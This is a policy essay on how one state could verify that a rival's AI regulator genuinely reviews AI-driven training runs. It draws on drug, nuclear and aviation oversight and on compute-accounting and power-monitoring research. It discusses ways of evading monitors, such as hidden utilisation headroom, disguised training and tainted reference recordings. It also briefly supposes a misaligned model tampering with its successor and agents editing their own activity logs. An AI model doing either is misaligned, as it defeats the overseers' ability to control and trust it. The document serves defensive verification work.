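When it was Britain's turn to be audited, senior inspectors from Finland, France and Spain spent five days at the country's medicines regulator, the MHRA. The MHRA's *Who inspects the inspectors* (2016) explains that American observers were there mainly to assess the quality of the European audit.

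The work took a long time, even between allies. In 1998 the two sides signed an agreement to recognise each other's inspections, but they never fully implemented it. The FDA started again in 2014 with Sweden, whose auditors came from Britain and Norway, according to Pharmacy Times' *Pharmaceutical inspections in Europe, US to get new framework*. It finished on 11 July 2019, when it recognised Slovakia, the last of the EU's then 28 member states. The assessments alone took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. The EU, which had only one American agency to assess, finished in July 2017.

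Even after recognition, the two sides exchange inspection reports, and each can still inspect any factory itself. Some of the FDA's reports contain trade secrets. A 2012 law lets the FDA share these with a foreign government once it has certified that the government can keep them confidential. B would likewise want to watch A's examiners at work, see their reports on individual cases and have the right to check for itself. American and European officials could agree to such access partly because neither side feared that the other would use a drug company's secrets to gain a military lead.

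The arrangement has lasted and spread. The FDA now recognises the human-drug inspectorates of all 27 EU members and has similar agreements with Switzerland and Britain, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Both sides evidently find it useful, but its survival is only weak evidence that the recognised inspectorates catch every bad factory. The FDA describes an inspection as "a snapshot in time" and accepts that two inspectors who visit the same plant on different days may see different things. Last year's inspection is still a fair guide to a factory that makes the same drugs by much the same process, but it is a poorer guide to an AI developer that changes its training methods from one model to the next.

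### What reviewers missed in Japan

In June 2007 ten senior regulators from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the country's nuclear power plants. Japan had invited them under an IAEA programme and chose what they would look at. They relied on NISA's self-assessment, documents, interviews, and observation of one inspection at a power plant. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the team's report, describes such reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and as a way for regulators to learn from one another.

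The team praised Japan's legal framework. It found NISA "effectively independent" of the agency that promoted nuclear energy and only suggested that the law could make this clearer. But the government had set NISA up inside that agency, as the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* later recorded.

The reviewers did notice weaknesses. They reported that accidents at foreign plants had usually led to no countermeasures in Japan, and that electricity companies had covered up incidents. NISA told them it had seen no sign of cover-ups since it improved its inspections. They also noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than its plants were designed to withstand, because it considered the plants safe enough already. They advised only that NISA should "continue to develop" its approach to such accidents.

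On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the cores of three reactors overheated and melted. Japan's parliament appointed a commission to investigate. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) concludes that regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its electricity. The nuclear regulator, NISA, also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this. NISA had tacitly allowed operators to delay structural reinforcement that new guidelines called for, and TEPCO had done none of that work on the three reactors by the time of the accident. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. According to Nuclear Engineering International's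 *A manmade accident*, it described the relationship as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control.

The dates are the most troubling part for B, because NISA already knew about the tsunami risk when the IAEA's foreign experts arrived, and their report did not identify its failure to act. The parliamentary commission had large advantages over them. It interviewed 1,167 people, could use parliament's powers to obtain documents, and knew which disaster it was trying to explain. The IAEA team had less than a week and saw mostly what its hosts had prepared. NISA seems to have been a cooperative host with no plan to deceive the team, whereas a regulator that was rubber-stamping a secret national project would prepare more carefully.

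Reviewers can also be right and have no effect. Another IAEA team criticised Japan's inspections in 2016, and a Japanese regulator who had helped that team said that the 2007 team had raised the same issue and Japan had never acted on it (Associated Press, 2016, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*). By then Japan had replaced NISA with a new authority, which took the criticism more seriously. World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* describes a follow-up mission that found real improvement. The review method had barely changed in those years, but the government had become more willing to act on the advice.

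### Relying on the FAA for the Boeing 737 MAX

Japan's reviewers mostly gave advice. Aviation authorities depend on one another's judgement much more directly. The country where a manufacturer designs an airliner leads its certification, and other countries usually accept most of that work after a limited check of their own. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted the design the same month, and China's aviation authority did so later that year.

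One of the aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

American law allowed the FAA to delegate much of its certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not grasp the change. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide what training airline crews need.

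Foreign authorities could see that the FAA had received an application, considered it and issued a decision. The weakness was in its assessment. An auditor would have found a large, experienced regulator with ample legal powers that was publicly known to delegate work to manufacturers. To discover that this delegation had failed on this aircraft, the auditor would have had to examine how the FAA handled one piece of software. Regulators of AI-driven training would be tempted to delegate in a similar way, since the developer's staff and AI agents will usually understand a new model better than any official does.

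After the second crash, foreign authorities grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA was still saying that it saw no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself. It reviewed parts of the design that it had previously left to the FAA, and its own pilots flew the modified aircraft. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. EASA took ten weeks longer and added its own requirements, including a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning. China ran its own review and approved the modified aircraft in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, almost four years after the grounding. Safety concerns explain some of that delay.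 Poor trade relations with Washington may also have contributed, though an outsider can't easily tell how much.

Both authorities responded by examining the aircraft themselves, rather than by auditing the FAA more thoroughly and then trusting it again. They could do this because Boeing wanted to sell the aircraft in their markets and had to give them what they asked for. B would have no such leverage over a company in A that was training a model for its own use.

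### What an audit could tell B about one run

Auditors could learn most about *assessment*. They could check whether A's examiners have the skills, time and equipment to test a frontier model. They could also read some of the examiners' past files and, if A agreed, watch them work on a current one. The audit would reveal, for example, if the office had six lawyers and no engineers, and would show B whether the regulator is able to carry out a genuine examination.

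To assess *enforcement*, auditors could confirm that the regulator has the power to stop a training run and check how often it has used that power. The low scores ICAO gives for resolving safety problems suggest that auditors are fairly good at spotting an authority that finds faults but doesn't make sure they are fixed. They could not tell whether a particular developer is currently meeting its conditions.

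*Submission* is harder to audit. The auditors could check that the law requires developers to file, and they could compare the filings with a list of known AI companies. The FDA could ask a European inspectorate for its list of drug factories, but A's regulator may know only of the training runs that developers have reported.

Auditors would learn least about who actually makes the regulator's decisions. A minister can settle the important cases by telephone even when the law guarantees the regulator's independence and its staff sincerely describe it to visitors as independent. Reviewers of NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator, asked about its independence and received a satisfactory answer.

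Even a thorough audit is much more likely to detect frequent rubber-stamping than an isolated case. Suppose A's regulator decides eight cases a year, and auditors come every five years and examine ten of the 40 files at random. If the regulator rubber-stamped five of the 40, the auditors have a 78 per cent chance of picking at least one of those. If it rubber-stamped only one, the chance is 25 per cent. These figures assume that the auditors would recognise a sham examination from its file, which they might not. A state with a good reputation to protect would probably cheat rarely, and do so on the training run that mattered most to it.

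The auditors could also come too late. A 100-day run can begin and end between two visits, and the developer might have used the finished model to build several more before anyone opened the file. Annual audits of every file would shorten the delay, but they would need far more access than A can reasonably expect under certification, and they would still usually come after the model existed.

When ICAO declares a "significant safety concern", it means that a state is not overseeing aviation properly. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* cautions that this does not necessarily point to a fault in any particular airline or aircraft. A good audit of a state also does not guarantee that a particular aircraft is safe, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. Similarly, if B hears that a large AI-driven run has started in A, a good audit of A's regulator from two years ago gives B some reason to expect a proper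 review, but no way to find out whether this run is getting one.

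## The view that the computing should be checked instead of the regulator

Some researchers think that B should worry less about A's officials and instead check the machines, which every large training run needs. If B could find out how much computing A's data centres had done and what it was for, B could compare that record with the list of runs that A's regulator says it has received. A large run missing from the list would never have reached the regulator. B could also check whether a run that the regulator had approved on condition that it stop at 10²⁶ FLOP did stop there.

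B could learn either of these things without trusting anyone in A's government. The approach could confirm submission and a good part of enforcement for the run that worries B, possibly while that run is still going on.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan that draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and small companies. They chose to count computing instead of electricity, which has too many other uses, or code and data, which take up so little space that inspectors could hardly keep track of them.

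Under their plan, B checks whether the chips did the work that the operator declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether A has other large collections of chips that B doesn't know about. A state that wants to cheat will do so where B's checks are weakest, so B's chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check succeeds. Baker and colleagues treat a missing approval as a breach of the rules, separate from a false declaration. An operator may declare its work honestly and hope nobody notices that it never got the approval it needed.

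### Building the ledger

The central method is *compute accounting*, which compares all the work a set of chips could have done with the work their operator has declared. It is similar to the bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors do, but measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) instead of kilograms.

B first needs a register of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to locate them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start at once if governments let them in. Alternatively, new chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply shows the chip is near the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted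 the key could fake the chip's location.

The register also has to stay accurate. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips already in use are harder to cover, because inspectors would have to find out after the fact where they had gone. One estimate they cite put shipments of the H100, a chip made by the leading AI chipmaker Nvidia, at 1.5 to 2 million in 2024 alone.

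Next, B works out how much the registered chips could have computed:

Work done = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the speed a chip achieves as a share of its peak speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and how well engineers wrote the software. In training, developers commonly reach around 50 per cent.

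The operator must then keep records of what the chips did, including the code, the data and the *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. It can keep these files private and give B only a *hash* of each one at the time. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. B learns almost nothing about the model from the hashes, but the operator cannot change a file later without B noticing, because the hash would no longer match.

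B tests the records by repeating randomly chosen parts of the recorded work. For a training run, B's experts would choose two neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training from the earlier one to the later one. The resulting model should nearly match the later checkpoint. Small differences are normal because AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice.

This has to happen somewhere that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose small data centres in which B would supply and run the chips. A would control the outer room, check that nobody walked out with a storage device, and limit how much information could leave.

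A successful repeat is good evidence but not proof, because an operator might invent a training history that never took place but that B can still reproduce. Researchers have proposed defences against this, such as making the operator start from random values it did not choose. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these defences are rules of thumb with few experiments behind them, although a new trick would have to get past many of them at once.

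Finally, B has to look for chips missing from the register. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than hunting for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few factories to watch, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and inspectors might have to monitor centres with as few as 5,000 chips. Satellite images and suppliers' records would still help, but Baker and colleagues class them as extras because a determined state could get around them.

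If all of this works, the operator can show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden run.

### How small the gap would have to be

Suppose A has a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. They run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the operator's declared work accounts for 95 per cent of this, the other 5 per cent is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. B would have to account for about 97 per cent to bring the gap below that threshold. The table shows how the gap grows with the size of the data centre.

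| Share of work unaccounted for | Gap with 100,000 chips (FLOP) | Gap with 1,000,000 chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

With a million chips, even a 1 per cent gap is three times the EU's figure.

The run in the example is twenty times the size of a gap of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gap could not hide another run that big. But it could hide a good deal of further training on a model the company already has. Gaps can also add up, so if A had twenty data centres of this size, 5 per cent of each would be enough for a whole extra run. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds lower than B needs, to leave a margin for such combinations.

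Uncertainty about utilisation could easily produce a gap of this size. In 90 days the 100,000 chips run for 216 million chip-hours. If B assumes that utilisation cannot exceed 40 per cent, the declared work appears to fill all of those hours. But suppose the operator's engineers have quietly reached 44 per cent. They can finish the declared work in about 196 million chip-hours and use the other 20 million for another 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work.

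B could guard against this by assuming 44 per cent from the start. An honest operator that manages only 40 per cent would then seem to have 20 million chip-hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest operators reach the higher figure, but between rivals that would mean B teaching A to get more out of its chips.

Electricity use offers an independent check on total computing, since every operation uses some. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, from measurements on the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, that a power meter alone only weakly constrains hidden work. The most energy-intensive operations measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, so the same amount of electricity could power very different amounts of work.

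When they assumed that B also knew the number format of the declared work (how precisely the chip stores each number), 0.41 to 1.16 times the chip's peak capacity could still go unnoticed. The lower figure is the amount they hid in a test, and the upper one is a theoretical limit. The limit can exceed 1 because chips handle some formats faster than others. It also includes operations too trivial to train anything, so it probably overstates the danger.

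Under the strictest assumptions the limit fell to 0.059. Those assumptions require B to re-run the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, among other things, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe the clock. These figures are shares of what a chip could do at full speed, not of the work it actually did. At full speed the 100,000 chips in the example could do 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and 0.059 of that is about 4.6 × 10²⁵, more than four times the EU's figure. This conversion assumes that a data centre behaves like one large chip, which the measurements do not establish.

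### Recording a data centre's traffic

B could also use a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, to look at the data that chips exchange. Chips that train a model together constantly swap results, and B's analysts could compare samples of this traffic with the work that the operator declared. They could not yet do so reliably, because nobody has worked out how to confirm from the traffic that the chips ran only the declared code.

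The traffic is also far too heavy to store in full. Baker and colleagues estimate that connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, and those between individual chips around a terabyte a second. A tap would fill a one-terabyte disk within seconds, so it could store only a small random sample. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced equipment to fit them.

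Both sides have to trust the recording device. A would be letting a rival attach equipment to its most valuable computers, and that equipment might copy secrets or sabotage the data centre. B would be relying on a device in A's building, where A's engineers might tamper with it or swap it. Each side would have good reason to refuse a device that the other built alone.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design after examining it thoroughly. A could take apart a random sample of the taps to look for hidden functions. B could put the taps in tamper-evident enclosures and inspect some of them on each visit.

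*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way around part of this problem that doesn't require A and B to both trust any single processor. A device would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and hash the data passing in or out. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light in two, would send the stream of hashes to both B and A, so A could confirm that B was receiving only hashes. The two sides would jointly generate any random numbers the device needed, using a procedure that works like a coin toss neither can rig.

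The operator would store the data itself, and B could demand at any time that a secure facility check some of it against the hashes. If the operator has misreported a share *p* of its records and B checks *k* of them at random, B's chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would give B a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The design builds on a 2025 study led by Harack and Trager, which proposed "digital perimeters" to create a fixed record of a data centre's traffic in a similar way.

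Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, not a working product. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A more serious limitation for B is that the taps sit at the entrance, where they make it hard to take the results of undeclared work out of the building but do not directly prevent the work. A company could train a successor to do AI research and then put it to work in the same data centre.

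### Recognising training from the outside

In 2026 researchers tested whether an observer can tell what a chip is doing from its electricity use and similar readings. They mostly tried to distinguish training from *inference*, which is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both pass data through the model, but training also repeatedly calculates how the model should change and updates it, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the chip's power use.

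Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip widely used in data centres. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models and did 25 other things, including sitting idle. Software then sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. The researchers tested the software on AI models they had not used to develop it, and it was right 97 per cent of the time.

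The probe belongs to the verifier, so the operator can't simply make it report something false. But somebody has to install and guard it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, avoided the extra equipment by using readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected these once a second from nine types of chip, over 1,404 runs and about 117 hours of chip time. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

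That method would be far cheaper to deploy, and it covers much more varied hardware. However, its readings come from inside machines that A's companies control. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware protects the readings from tampering, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that such protection does not yet exist. The outside probe therefore gives stronger evidence to a verifier that distrusts the operator, even though its experiment was smaller.

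Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else. Most of the disguises failed, but some made training harder to detect, and a government would have much more time and money to develop them than these researchers had.

Rahman and Tajdari report that their software wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of non-training runs. At that rate, checking each of 100,000 chips once would produce about 3,000 false alarms in a data centre that was doing nothing wrong. B could not send inspectors after each alarm, so it would have to look for patterns across many chips.

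*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an approach that suits an agreement in which operators declare all their work. The software learned from recordings of permitted work, here inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. Kimpson tested it on one H200 GPU and a small language model with 168 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

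The recordings lasted 23.4 hours. On the test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training, from five seconds to four minutes long, among the declared inference. The monitor found all 188 episodes that counted towards the result, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during declared inference, but that lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

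An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor went off for harmless non-AI work as well as for training, and the operator might have an innocent reason for the change. If the agreement requires operators to declare everything, B can still ask for an explanation.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip was doing that work. B would at least notice that something was wrong. It is more dangerous if training has got into the recordings of permitted work, because the monitor can then classify later training as normal and raise no alarm. B might take this to mean that no training is happening.

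Kimpson compares this to a known problem in nuclear verification, where inspectors who compare warheads with a template must first establish that the template is genuine. B's inspectors would need to witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. They should also occasionally test the monitor with work they know is training. A monitor that passes this test may still miss training that looks more like permitted work.

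### From one chip to a data centre

The ledger example involves 216 million chip-hours, about nine million times Kimpson's 23.4. Kimpson's model was also tiny. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, more than 400 times as many as Kimpson's, but on no more than eight chips at a time. In a data centre, thousands of chips share power supplies and cooling, and one operator may run many different models for customers whose demands change by the hour. Each kind of permitted work would have to be recorded separately in the reference, and Kimpson did not test how much the effort of recording would grow.

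Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a whole facility, but with simulated power readings. In a large training run, the chips all compute at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Software that followed this rhythm for five minutes detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a verifier who treated each separately would get about three false alarms a day.

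The best disguise tested escaped detection over a full day in 13 per cent of runs. In small training experiments, it also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. This extra computing may deter cheating more than the detection rate does, because a state that must roughly double its computing to hide a run gains a much smaller lead from it. But the figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and the method detects a rhythm that other kinds of work can also produce.

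These detectors would be most useful at a site that A had declared for inference only. At a site where A openly trains models, B learns nothing new by detecting training. B wants to know whether the run is the one the regulator approved, and it needs the hashes, checkpoints and repeated samples to check that. Power readings also would not show whether people or AI agents were directing the work, and some of that work may need only a few chips.

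Meters inside the chips could make the ledger much more precise by counting operations directly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms, including this one, and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

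The security of current chips is also doubtful. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke leading companies' protections. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari argues that a treaty could work with imperfect protection if inspectors could detect tampering afterwards, much as the IAEA relies on its seals.

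Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, because inspectors can often make up for missing technology if states grant them enough access. On present evidence, inspectors could count the chips at known sites fairly soon. Accounting for 97 per cent of what those chips had done is much harder, and nobody has yet shown that it can be done in a working data centre.

### What a complete ledger would leave out

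Suppose the engineers solved all of these problems and B had a complete ledger of A's computing. B looks up a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer filed its plan on 1 March, the regulator approved it on 20 March, and the run began the next day and stopped at the approved limit. B can be confident that the developer submitted its plan, and it knows that the developer obeyed the limit.

B could not check every condition this way. If the regulator had also required a person to approve each change that AI agents made to the training method, the chips would have done the same work whether that person studied the changes or approved them without reading them.

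B would learn even less from the ledger about what the regulator did between 1 and 20 March. Testing an AI model uses computing, so the ledger might show whether any testing took place. If A's regulator claimed to have spent two weeks testing the developer's current model and B found no chip-hours for it, B would have good reason to think the claim was false. If B did find the chip-hours, it would know that somebody had run some tests, but not whether anyone with the power to refuse had read the results.

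B could also test the finished model. Baker and colleagues include such tests in their plan, in a facility that both sides trust. B would then have its own evidence of whether the model was dangerous, which might matter more to it than anything in A's files. But testing the model, like repeating the regulator's tests a year later, would not show whether the regulator had examined the run before approving it.

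## The view that outside inspectors should sit in on the review

Even a complete ledger would not show B what A's officials did between receiving the developer's plan on 1 March and approving it on 20 March. An inspector working in their office would know whether anyone ran tests, whether officials argued over the results, and whether someone had written the approval before the results came back.

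The main argument for putting outsiders inside the review is that the best witnesses to assessment and decision are people who watch the officials at work or question them soon afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted a version of this argument for his own company, promising to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow AI development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei was less hopeful about states, and ranked a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors among the hardest things for rival governments to agree on.

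Another reason for inspectors to sit in is that testing a finished model can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) might also tamper with its successor while the misaligned model is still in internal use. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would gain work from a rule requiring inspectors to be present, but its point about timing applies to any review of successor training.

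### Three ways to see inside a review

B could station observers in A permanently. An observer at the regulator would see who read the developer's plan, how long they spent on it, which tests they ran and who objected. She would probably see most of the decision-making too, though a minister could still phone the head of the agency privately. An observer at the developer could check that the training run under way is the one in the plan, and that a person really studies each change the agents make before approving it. B would therefore want observers in both places, though they wouldn't help much with a developer B had never heard of.

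Letting B read the regulator's file after the decision would be less intrusive. One visiting team could cover many reviews, and A could choose the room and watch the visitors. But the file contains only what officials wrote down, and a dishonest regulator could put it together just before the visit. To make that harder, the regulator could send B a hash of each document on the day it was finished, as data centre operators would for their checkpoints. B could then detect any objection added or test result improved later. A dishonest regulator would therefore have to fake the review while it was supposedly happening.

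B's experts could also repeat part of the assessment. They might pick three of the regulator's twenty tests and run them on the same saved copy of the model. If their results matched the regulator's, somebody had really run those tests, because invented figures would be unlikely to match on all three. However, the developer might have run them instead of the regulator.

Companies have already let outsiders test unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. Repeating a test exactly is harder. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites a warning from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face that reproducing a test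 may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The software around an AI agent can also matter so much that a weaker model outperforms a stronger one. B would therefore need the regulator's whole set-up, and A would have to give a rival what it most wanted to protect.

### What the review file should hold

A file on an AI-driven successor run should contain enough detail for someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct the argument that led to the approval. The table lists what B should ask for and how it could check each part.

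| Part of the file | What it should contain | What B could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Every test on the current model and on saved copies of the successor, including the failures and the raw transcripts | A repeat of a few tests, and the chip-hours that the tests would have used |
| The AI's role | The parts of the design, coding and experiments that AI systems led, and the person who approved each | The developer's logs, and interviews with those people |
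| Reviewers' objections | Each concern with its author and date, including those the regulator overruled | Interviews with the reviewers |
| Conditions set | Limits on computing, required sign-offs and points at which the run must pause | The compute ledger, and observers at the developer |
| Changes made | The plan before and after the review, with the reason for each change | The hashes of both versions |

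The objections and the changes are the most valuable parts of the file, because they are evidence of whether the review could have ended differently. If an examiner wrote on 6 March that the agents could edit their own activity logs, and the plan of 14 March removed that ability, B has good evidence that someone read the plan and had some influence over it. B would want to ask the examiners about a file with no objections, though such a file would not prove that the review was a sham.

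A percentage is not enough to describe the AI's role. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that under Anthropic's definition, a person supervises and approves the output but need not understand it.

B should also insist on the full file, since a public summary can leave out the doubts. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, considered it more likely too high than too low, and still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR read that version and calculated a factor of 1.97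 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A good file reader also asks questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February, it received five passages the company had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Afterwards METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in its updated review. B's inspectors would want the same right to ask questions, with a deadline for the answers.

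### How many files B would have to read

Suppose A's regulator has approved 40 runs, and 4 of the reviews were shams. B's inspectors draw 8 files at random. The chance that all 8 are genuine is

(36/40) × (35/39) × … × (29/33) ≈ 0.39

so they have a 61 per cent chance of drawing at least one sham. That figure flatters them, because a competent forgery looks like a real file. If they recognise each sham only half the time, their chance of exposing at least one falls to 35 per cent.

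| Files read | Chance of drawing at least one sham | Chance of exposing one, if inspectors recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61% | 35% |
| 16 | 88% | 60% |
| 40 | 100% | 94% |

Inspectors who always recognised a sham would do about as well with 8 files as less skilled ones would with 16. B might therefore gain as much from sending better inspectors, or from getting the right to interview the examiners, as from doubling the number of files.

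B could also choose its files from the largest runs. If all 4 shams were among the ten largest, and the inspectors drew their 8 files from those ten, their chance of exposing at least one would rise from 35 to 88 per cent. Once A noticed that B favoured large runs, it could cheat on a mid-sized one, so B should still pick some files at random.

Inspectors also make the opposite mistake of condemning genuine files. If they did this to one genuine file in ten, a random draw of 8 would produce at least one false accusation 53 per cent of the time, more often than it would expose a real sham. B could not treat a single condemned file as proof that A had cheated. It would need a second step, such as questioning the officials named in the file or repeating the tests.

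### Inspectors who already work on site

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a treaty that halts some AI research. One is to keep full-time auditors inside the riskiest organisations. This follows the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 to observe daily operations.

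Those inspectors work for their own country's regulator. Foreign resident inspectors are rarer, but the Cold War had some. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They watched for banned missiles leaving the gates. B's observers would have to do something closer to judging whether officials are thinking properly, which nobody asked the missile inspectors to do.

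The nearest thing to having outside inspectors sit in on the review began in the autumn of 2026. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes Amodei's pledge to give evaluators desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures, and to let them publish their main findings and name any access they had not received. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a team from METR this kind of access. The team's six members use company equipment and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see. Anthropic says it cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but EconoTimes reports that the company decides what falls into them.

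The first results came out on 5 November and addressed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a question close to B's own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its broad conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove secrets that could help other developers. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible readings, and the researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. Experts with unusually good access can therefore reach a judgement that B would have to take largely on trust.

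Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly. She therefore thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can tell a tough investigation from a friendly one. A treaty could hardly require A to publish its review files, but B could send several experts and let them disagree in writing. That would give its government some of the same protection against one bad inspector.

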